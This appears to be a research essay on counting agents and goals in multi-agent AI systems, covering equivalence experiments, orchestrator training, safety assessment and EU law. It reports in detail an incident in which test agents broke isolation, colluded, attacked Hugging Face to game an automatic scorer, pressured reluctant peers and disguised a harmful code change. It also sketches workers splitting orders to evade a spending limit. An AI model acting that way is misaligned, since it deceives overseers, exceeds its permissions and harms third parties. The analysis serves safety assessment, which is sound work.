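In Goldberg's view, whether a component counts as a separate agent depends on whether it has private state that lasts from one call to the next. Suppose a coding agent twice asks a search agent for documentation. If the search agent starts afresh each time, it works like an ordinary function in a program, which uses memory while it runs and then clears it. If it remembers the first search, it can respond to "find more of the same". Both privacy and persistence are necessary. If the coding agent could read the search agent's memory, one might as well count the two as a single agent.

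Goldberg's more demanding requirement is that agents operate independently in time. A separate agent sends a message without waiting for the answer, and it may receive messages while it is busy with something else. It can then reply, ignore them or refuse. In most language-model systems, the components take turns instead.

The argument is convincing about names, but it doesn't show that systems with several loops have only one goal, because calling a part a "tool" doesn't change its goals. If the summariser slightly favoured documents from one publisher, it would still favour them under the new name.

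### One conversation in place of several

Researchers have tested whether one model can replace a group of agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) considers groups whose members all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the workflow. In place of such a group, a single model holds one long conversation and receives each member's instructions at that member's turn.

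The paper proves that the two arrangements can be exactly equivalent:

$$H_T^{\text{single}} \stackrel{d}{=} H_T^{\text{multi}}$$

where $H_T$ is the complete record of messages and tool results after $T$ steps, and the symbol means that every possible record is equally likely either way. The proof goes step by step. If the records match so far, the same member goes next, and the same model reads the same instructions and history, so the next message has the same probabilities too. This requires that tools always respond to the same input in the same way, that the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history and tool results, and that both arrangements generate text by the same fixed rule or with the same random numbers.

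In the experiments, a search algorithm called AFlow designed a workflow for each kind of task, and GPT-4o mini carried it out both ways. The table gives average scores out of 100 and total costs in dollars. The costs for one conversation are estimates that assume the model never processes the same text twice.

| Task | Separate agents | One conversation | Cost, separate | Cost, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
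| Programming (HumanEval) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 1.13 | 0.70 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 2.34 | 2.04 |
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The scores are close but not identical, and the theorem doesn't quite cover the experiment. The theorem assumes that the separate agents all get the same history, but in practice each gets only what the workflow passes on, while the single model gets the full history. That extra context may have hurt the single model on HotpotQA, and it may have helped in another run with an open model, Qwen-3 8B, where the programming score rose from 86.8 to 90.5.

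Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, replaces three or four model calls with one, in which the model works through sections such as "decompose", "solve" and "verify". Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA, while the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, fell by about 54% on average. Both versions scored 100% on a third test, on programming, but it checked only whether the code was syntactically valid.

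Li also states that such a replacement is possible only when the messages can be put in sequence without losing information, the agents have no private state, and they all run on the same model. Pipelines, routers with workers, and a writer with a critic meet these conditions, but independent samples, agents with hidden information, and debates don't.

Li's treatment of debates is odd. Two debaters pass messages back and forth, just as a writer and a critic do. If both debaters run on the same model and read the same transcript, they seem to meet all three of Li's conditions. They differ from the writer and critic in having opposed objectives, which Li mentions as an obstacle but doesn't include among the conditions. Opposed objectives shouldn't prevent one model from writing both sides of a debate, any more than they prevent a novelist from writing an argument between two characters.

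This limits what the equivalence can show about goals. If two arrangements produce every record with the same probability, it would be strange to find two goal-directed parties in one and a single party in the other, but both could contain two. In System C, one model could write the turns of both the binding agent and the manufacturing agent, following each agent's score when writing its turns, and the conversation would contain the same conflict as before. The number of goals can be larger or smaller than the number of loops.

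### Whether more agents do better

Other researchers have studied when extra agents improve results. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most recent from 2025. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent workers whose answers are simply joined together, workers under an orchestrator, workers who debate with one another, and workers who have an orchestrator and also message one another directly. All designs had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

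On financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers scored 80.8% higher on average than the single agent (0.631 against 0.349). On a test of crafting objects in Minecraft, independent workers scored 70% lower than the single agent (0.170 against 0.568). Across all tasks and group designs, the average effect of using a group was a loss of 0.3%.

Records of individual runs help explain the difference. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial task, by contrast, the agents could usefully study news, company filings and operations at the same time. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.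 Their statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. Two of the six tests used just 20 problems per combination.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups equal numbers of tokens to think with. They start from a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is what a worker has read about some question $X$, and $Z$ is a report written from $Y$ alone, then

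$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A worker that reads fifty papers and returns one page can't give the orchestrator more information about the target than the papers contain, and will usually give it less. A single agent that made perfect use of everything it read would have no such loss. Groups should therefore catch up when a single agent handles long texts badly, or when the group may spend more.

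Their experiments with questions that require several facts mostly agree. In the breakdown in *PACE* (2026), debating agents led the single agent by an average of 0.077 when each system had 100 thinking tokens, but that limit cut off the reasoning of both. The single agent led by 0.012 at 500 tokens and by 0.023 to 0.035 from 1,000 to 10,000. *PACE* attributes the contrast with Kim and colleagues' more mixed results to differences in the tasks and to their study holding steps equal rather than thinking tokens.

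Other results favor groups of agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof that the relative advantage of a group grows without limit as a task gets deeper, and a system that completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a separate model call. Single agents have difficulty with very long histories, and shorter histories keep out irrelevant material. Li found that as a library grew from 5 to 200 skills, a single model chose the right one reliably up to a certain size and then became much worse, particularly when the skills resembled each other. Some of the advantage of groups comes from using more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that Claude's research feature uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one.

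These studies help developers choose a design, but a group's higher score is no evidence that its members have goals of their own, since ten calculators would also finish a set of sums faster than one. The information argument is more relevant to goals, because a worker that has to leave things out decides what the orchestrator will know. If the worker had a goal of its own, it could pursue that goal by choosing what to leave out.

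### Differences that remain after renaming

**Private information.** Private information makes some strategies possible, such as bluffing. Suppose the manufacturing agent in System C would accept any design that scores at least 0.5 for manufacture but tells the binding agent that it needs 0.8. The bluff may work if the agents have separate histories, but if one shared conversation contained both agents' notes, the binding agent could read the true figure. A part can also have private information without having a strategy, as a password store does.

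**Lasting memory.** A worker that disappears after its report can't return a favour next month, while the members of System C can. Memory lets a goal extend beyond one task. But a search engine that stores a user's earlier queries also has memory, and a worker without memory might pursue a goal very persistently for the ten minutes it runs.

**Refusing and asking back.** Refusing to continue without more information doesn't make a system an agent, since even a web form can require a postcode. A worker's refusals are more informative when they change with the consequences. If it declines to design a protein when it learns that the protein is poisonous, but accepts an equally difficult request for a medicine, it is responding to more than the form of the request.

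When workers can message each other, the orchestrator no longer sees everything that happens between them, and they may settle on a plan that it didn't give them. But agents can also coordinate without messages. The number-guessing groups that Riedl studied did so once their instructions included thinking about what the other agents might do.

To check whether particular agents had taken on lasting roles, Riedl shuffled the guesses between agents and compared the results. Better coordination did not clearly bring more success, since success rates did not differ significantly across the three sets of instructions, with 200 groups under each.

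So one sentence in a prompt can bring a group closer to IBM's definition of a multi-agent system without changing the group's code. The effect also depends on the model. Groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mostly kept overshooting, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile their own search strategy with the group's feedback.

Parts of a system are more likely to have different goals if they were trained on different rewards than if they are copies of one model assigned different roles. Running on different models isn't enough to give the parts different goals, since two developers may have trained their models for much the same thing. Copies of one model can still receive conflicting instructions.

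### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a real system similar to the three protein systems. It is a group of language-model "scientists" that designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. A human researcher set the project. A "principal investigator" agent led a team that included an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, while another agent acted as critic. The agents worked in meetings, some with the whole team and some with a single agent.

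The team chose three existing programs and wrote code to combine them. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggested mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each nanobody would fit against its target, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. This process produced 92 designs for the laboratory, two of which bound better to newer variants of the virus and still bound well to the original.

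The three programs are tools for the same reason as the predictor in System A.

The scientists are harder to classify. Each has a prompt that states its title, expertise, role and goal. But all of them run on the same model, and the participants in a team meeting read one another's contributions. A single model could play every part, much as in the workflow experiments. The goals in the prompts also fit together, since each scientist is supposed to use its expertise to help the project.

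A sentence that begins "your goal is" may or may not give a model that goal. One could test this by telling only the AI immunologist that the team's best option makes immunology unnecessary for the rest of the project. If it wants the project to succeed, it should still support that option, but if it wants immunology to matter, it should argue against it. Swanson and colleagues were testing nanobodies and didn't run such an experiment. Without one, it seems most reasonable to call the AI scientists specialised parts of one agent that shares its goal with the human researcher.

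### Kimi K2.5 and its frozen workers

Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can work as an "agent swarm" that resembles System B. An orchestrator decides how to divide a task, creates workers for the pieces and runs up to a hundred of them in parallel. According to Moonshot's technical report, the company trained only the orchestrator during the swarm's training. The workers ran on earlier, frozen versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their reports as observations from the environment. In IBM's terms, the orchestrator learned to call other agents as tools.

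Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator mainly for the final result. It also gave a bonus for starting parallel workers, because the orchestrator might otherwise have done everything itself, and another for subtasks that workers completed, because the orchestrator might otherwise have started useless workers to collect the first bonus. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero as training went on. A permanent bonus for delegation could have taught the orchestrator to treat delegation as a goal rather than a means to the final result.

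If Moonshot had rewarded the swarm for something else, the orchestrator would have learned a different policy, but the workers would have stayed the same. In a causal model of this stage of training, the swarm's reward therefore influences the orchestrator's policy but not the workers', which supports describing the swarm as one agent with tools.

Because the workers' parameters were frozen while the orchestrator trained, the swarm's reward didn't give the workers a goal for the overall result. They may still have goals, since their earlier training rewarded success at tasks, and a worker may try quite hard to complete its subtask. The workers may even have a goal for the overall result once people use the system. If they then run on the finished model, they have the same parameters as the trained orchestrator, including whatever it learned about the swarm's success.

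The groups that Zarov and colleagues trained are different because every agent received credit for the collective result. Such training gives workers more reason to adapt to the overall goal, and Epoch AI expects future agents to train together. It may become harder to call the parts of such a system tools, and easier to model the whole as one agent.

### What the architecture shows about Systems A, B and C

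The architectural facts differ in how much they reveal about goals.

| Fact about a part | Effect on headcount | Bearing on goals |
|---|---|---|
| It has its own loop, prompt or job title | Adds an agent for Microsoft | None by itself |
| Others call it through a tool interface | Makes it part of the caller's environment for IBM | None by itself |
| It has private memory that lasts | Adds an agent for Goldberg | Lets a goal extend across tasks and stay hidden |
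| It can refuse or veto | Often taken as a sign of autonomy | Depends on whether refusals respond to consequences |
| It learned from its own reward or follows its own score | None | Good reason to suspect a separate goal |

If the planner in System A is a language model, the system has one loop, and Microsoft, IBM and Goldberg would all count one agent. If the planner is a person, the software contains no agents. The developers could raise the count under Microsoft's definition by putting the predictor inside a second loop, in which a small language model tidied the sequence, ran the predictor and described the shape in words. This would give the planner a more convenient tool, but the system's goals would not need to change.

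System B has several agents under Microsoft's definition, because each worker chooses its own tools and decides when to stop. It has one under Goldberg's, because the workers keep nothing after they report, and one under IBM's unless the workers and the orchestrator model each other's plans. To find out whether a worker has a goal of its own, it would be more useful to know what its training rewarded and how its report changes when the consequences change than to know which definition its developer prefers.

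System C has two agents under all three, provided each member considers what the other wants. It also has two goals, because each member receives its own score. If both members instead receive the sum of the two scores, there are still two agents, but they share one goal.

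## Why the count matters for safety assessment and law

A safety assessor who miscounts the agents in a system can test every part, find nothing wrong, and miss a goal that only the whole system pursues. An assessor can also make the opposite error and conclude that a system is powerful because it contains many agents exchanging messages, even though none of them can act on the world.

Suppose a laboratory runs a version of System B with three workers. One compares suppliers' prices, one can place orders of up to €1,000, and one approves invoices. An assessor who examines them one at a time will find that none of them can spend a large sum. But an orchestrator whose goal is to buy a €20,000 machine can have the second worker order it in twenty parts and the third approve each invoice. If the system instead had thirty workers and none of them could place an order, they could not spend the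 laboratory's money, however long they discussed the machine.

When the plan belongs to the orchestrator, testing the orchestrator could reveal it. An actor-critic system is harder to assess because neither the actor nor the critic has the goal that the pair pursues.

### Risks that belong to the group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways interacting AI systems can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people need them to act independently. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.

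*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* takes up this last worry, that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent". It also mentions the dangers that agents that each act rationally may use up a shared resource, and that agents with harmless abilities may combine them to carry out a cyberattack. Overusing a shared resource is a different sort of problem from forming a super-agent. Neither the individual agents nor the group wants the resource to run out, so an assessor who looks only for hidden goals will miss this kind of harm. Making the group more unified could prevent it, since agents that behaved more like a single agent would probably conserve the resource.

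*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about abilities. It argues that artificial general intelligence might first appear in a group of less general agents with complementary skills, rather than as the single system expected in most safety research. It proposes that such agents deal with one another in controlled markets, wholly or partly closed off from the real economy, with audits, reputations and oversight. An assessor would then examine the transactions between agents as well as the agents themselves.

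Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, also recommend assessing effects at the level of the whole. In one of their scenarios, trading agents in an electricity grid cause volatile prices by copying one another's behaviour, or keep prices high without agreeing to. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce from the behaviour of the individual components. That seems right if the assessor has only a separate test result for each component. But we could work out what the actor and critic would do together from their two rules and how they were connected. So an assessor who knows how the parts affect one another may be able to predict the whole system's misbehaviour before it happens.

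Finding only one agent is also no reason to relax, because a central planner may, as rorygreig suggested, keep to its goal more consistently than a group. For example, a plan might work only if ten decisions in a row serve the same goal. If the decisions are independent, a central planner that gets each one right 99% of the time will complete the plan about 90% of the time. A group that gets each one right 90% of the time, because its members work toward different goals, will complete it only about 35% of the time.

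People can inspect or switch off a central planner in one place, while a group of agents may carry on after losing some of its members. Knowing the number of agents therefore helps an assessor decide where to look, but one agent isn't generally safer than many.

### A test case with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),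 a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and these agents began looking for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. According to METR, the attack was mainly a search for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. These descriptions are compatible if the agents were pursuing a pass mark, while OpenAI wanted them to demonstrate the skill the mark was supposed to measure.

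There are at least three ways to count the agents involved.

**One agent in many copies.** About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so counting models gives two. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because copies of one model with similar tasks already shared a lot of context. OpenAI reports that the research model had also trained during a period when agents were already exchanging messages without permission. Similar habits could therefore explain much of the similar behaviour.

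But the copies didn't treat one another as a single agent. Each had its own task, history and limit on running time. When one agent met another with exactly the same task, it chose a name to distinguish itself. Agents asked each other for information, apologised for false alarms and pressured reluctant ones. One declined to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious. A single agent spread over 1,200 processes might still need to pass information between them, but it's hard to see why it would need to persuade itself. The minority of agents running on the other model joined in too, so cooperation didn't depend on sharing a model.

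**A collective agent.** The agents were quite well organised at times. One took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and became a central coordinator, sending roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The group developed conventions for owning work, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans. METR believes the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

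The group also changed direction quickly. After one agent made a breakthrough on 11 July, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. This might be how a collective agent behaves when it finds a promising way to reach its goal, but several hundred separate agents might do the same if they had all read about the breakthrough.

The agents also often failed to coordinate. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to hold off. Many agents that joined the attack had no clear idea how it would help and just hoped to find something interesting. The central coordinator wasn't a main leader of the attack, and it seems to have lost interest when the attack turned up nothing for its own plans, though its transcript ends soon after.

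**Many agents with the same goal.** METR used AI agents to label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive, and the table lists the motives that matter most for the count.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
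| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The two most common motives make sense for an agent that only wants to pass its own task. Far fewer agents mentioned helping others. The METR researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully, but the gap is large.

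"The same goal" is ambiguous here, though. Two runners who both want to win a race have the same goal in one sense, but they want different outcomes. Likewise, an agent that wants to pass its own task wants something different from its neighbour, even if the two are identical copies. The agents could work together because a general way to fool the scorer would help them all, but with the same goals they would have been rivals if only one could have passed.

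### What the agents were willing to give up

The best evidence for a goal beyond each agent's own task is that some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances. Suppose such an experiment would raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, adding three passes on average. A collective agent that wanted as many passes as possible would run the experiment even on a member that was certain to pass, because it would gain three passes and lose one. An agent that cared only about its own task would refuse if it had any chance of passing. An agent with no chance left would lose nothing by agreeing, so even a slight inclination to help would be enough to make it agree.

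Most of the sacrifices METR describes are of this last, uninformative kind. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly run out of budget. One reluctant volunteer was told that it had no score left to lose. Another agent agreed despite having a very large budget left, but it reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

The agent that first thought of one of these experiments is a more revealing case. Shortly before submitting its work, when it still expected to pass, it put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%, decided the possible benefit was too small, and called the experiment off. This looks like an agent protecting its own result. However, it also thought the group already had good evidence on the question, so a collective agent might have made the same choice.

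Some of the behaviour is still hard to explain by self-interest. Agents freely gave away discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and a few passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. The researchers saw little explicit trading and didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work. The agents may have had a real concern for the group. Or they may have helped out of habit, since an OpenAI researcher said that their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Such a habit would produce the same generosity without any goal for the group's success.

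A sudden interruption gives a little more evidence about whether the goal depended on particular agents. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped, and work on the attack then fell sharply. Another agent was coordinating work by 13 July. If only a few coordinators had stopped and the remaining agents had quickly replaced them, this would suggest that the goal didn't depend on particular members. But so many agents stopped that the fall in activity may have had little to do with losing the coordinators.

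A proper experiment would tell some of the agents that they had already passed. An agent whose only goal was its own pass would have no reason to continue, while one whose goal was the group's success would keep working. A second experiment would offer agents with good prospects a sacrifice that clearly helped many others. METR couldn't run either experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The three researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the agents' point of view, and may have made their coordination sound more impressive than it was.

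I think the third reading fits best, with two additions. The agents were unusually ready to help one another, and for a few days they were organised enough that an observer could predict the group's next project by asking what would help it fool the scorer. The observer still had to look at an individual agent to predict whether it would obey a veto or give up its own task.

The incident is only partly an example of how testing each agent separately can miss a danger in the whole group. Individual agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and most carried on, so a good test of one agent could have found the underlying problem. But testing agents one at a time would have missed how much they could accomplish together and how fast one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others were doing.

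The size of the exchange is a poor measure of agency. The raw record contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which METR's analysis reduced to 70,000 messages and files. Using the raw count would make the measure about seventeen times as large for the same events.

### Regulators who count agents

In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego criticise two European bodies for defining agentic AI by the number of agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI" and uses the second term for an orchestrator that coordinates several agents. A European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask". Osmond and Jego would instead look at a system's permissions and its loop. They fear that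 definitions based on the number of agents create a safe harbour for single agents that already carry the same risks.

The definitions look more reasonable in context. As Osmond and Jego quote them, both bodies also require the system to pursue goals and plan with little human help, and the EDPS adds tools and memory. So neither would call thirty chatbots agentic just because they exchange messages. The EDPS also has a separate term for a single agent, so it still recognizes one even though it doesn't call it agentic.

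The EDPS text belongs to a series of foresight reports that, according to the EDPS's *TechSonar* page, aim to anticipate technology trends and contribute to debate within the European institutions. Osmond and Jego acknowledge that the description isn't legally binding. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy regardless of how many agents they contain, so a developer couldn't escape it by pointing out that its product has only one.

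The fear of a safe harbour is therefore exaggerated for now, but the risk would be more serious if a legislator copied either description into a rule about when companies must test their systems. A company could then avoid the rule by merging its AI workers into one long conversation, and earlier experiments with workflows showed that this may change the results very little.

Osmond and Jego go too far when they define agency only by loops and permissions. In the laboratory with three workers, the permissions were dangerous only in combination. Osmond and Jego also argue that an agent can't go beyond its prompt and permissions unless its developers failed to restrict it properly. OpenAI's restrictions did fail in the Hugging Face incident, but that doesn't explain why the agents tried so hard to get around them.

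Other authorities don't count agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. This definition avoids the problem of counting agents, but it is broad enough to include a program that translates letters with a language model. Guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales, which Osmond and Jego also criticise, focuses on tools, decisions and actions. These definitions don't help to identify a goal that exists only in a group, though they also don't treat a large group as a sign of one.

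### Choosing what to assess

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document about one model or family of models. Many of the tests behind it give the model tools, so they measure the model in one set-up. One such test led to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards its products have. OpenAI points out that these conditions don't reflect the versions customers use.

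Such a test may overstate what one customer could do with the finished product, because the product has more safeguards. It may also understate what many copies could do together, because the test is supposed to keep them apart.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) uses the named product as its unit. It documents 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. To be included, a system had to show a significant degree of goal-directedness and long-term planning, be able to work out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions, and affect the world with little human involvement. The last condition helps avoid mistaking conversation for action. None of the conditions concerns the number of agents.

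The index leaves out standalone models and most frameworks for building agents. It lists all releases of a product as one entry, even if they run on different models. This keeps the list manageable, but a product could change its underlying model, and perhaps its goals, without getting a new entry. Casper and colleagues also found a more basic problem. Only 6 of the 67 systems had a publicly reported external safety evaluation, so the rest had no public outside assessment of any unit.

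| What the assessor tests | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Knowledge, refusals and general habits | What the model can do once it has tools |
| The model with tools | What one agent can do in one set-up | Other agents, and the safeguards of the finished product |
| The named product | What a typical customer gets | Differences between versions and between customers' permissions |
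| The whole deployment | Combined permissions, and goals that appear only in the group | Outside agents that the group can reach |

The last row is the most informative and takes the most work. It also requires the assessor to know where the deployment ends. In July, OpenAI meant to test one agent at a time, but the system that needed assessing included every agent that could influence another, and OpenAI learned only later how large that system was. It would be sensible to test first whether the agents are isolated, and to treat agents that can reach one another as parts of one system until there is evidence that they don't affect each other.

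Nobody can assess every possible group of agents, since just twenty agents form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. An assessor could use the earlier criteria to choose where to start, such as with agents that receive a common reward, share persistent memory, or together hold permissions that would be dangerous if a single agent had them all. The choice also depends on the harm in question. Testing one worker may be enough to learn whether it leaks private data, but finding out whether a group of workers can evade a spending limit requires testing the group.

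### Responsibility for a worker's actions

It is less clear who should answer for a worker that causes harm while serving an orchestrator's goal. The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between a provider, who develops a system, and a deployer, who uses it. *Mind The Gap* describes a company that fits neither role neatly. The company downloads a model somebody else developed, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. It is a deployer of the model, but it has also created most of what makes the system an agent. Osmond and Jego see no clear framework in the Act for deciding who is liable for what such a system does.

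Data protection law distinguishes between a *controller* and a *processor*, which is closer to the distinction between an orchestrator and a worker. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* reports that Britain's data protection regulator advises organisations to settle these roles by contract at every layer of an agentic chain.

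Suppose a drug company's orchestrator directs a worker, rented from a software firm, to find patients who might suit a trial. If the worker follows instructions about which records to use and how, the drug company looks like the controller and the software firm like the processor. If the software firm has also set up the worker to keep the records for the firm's own project, European law treats the firm as a controller for that use, because it has decided on a new purpose. This legal distinction is similar to the idea that a part is a tool as long as its goal comes from outside.

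In the hard case between these, the worker might send the records to an outside service because that is the quickest way to sort them. It is serving the orchestrator's goal, but neither company chose the method. The companies can agree in advance by contract which of them will pay for such surprises, but they can't make the worker itself a responsible party, since the legal roles belong to people and organisations. Whether the worker has goals of its own then matters mostly as evidence of which company is at fault. If it leaks records whenever that is convenient, its supplier probably built or tested it badly. If it does so only when the orchestrator's instructions reward speed above everything else, the company that wrote those instructions may be more at fault.

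OpenAI ran all the agents in the July incident, so it was clear which company to ask for an explanation without deciding whether a coordinator or its followers were responsible. If the agents belonged to several companies, that decision could determine who had to pay. It would be difficult to make, because a quarter of the 100 agents whose motives METR labelled mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and agents may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

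Approval from other agents can confuse a reviewer too. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. An AI system reviewing the transcripts for METR suggested that this might be less concerning than it looked, partly because the agents on the message board had approved it. But those agents had no right to change Hugging Face's code either, so they couldn't give anyone else permission to do so.
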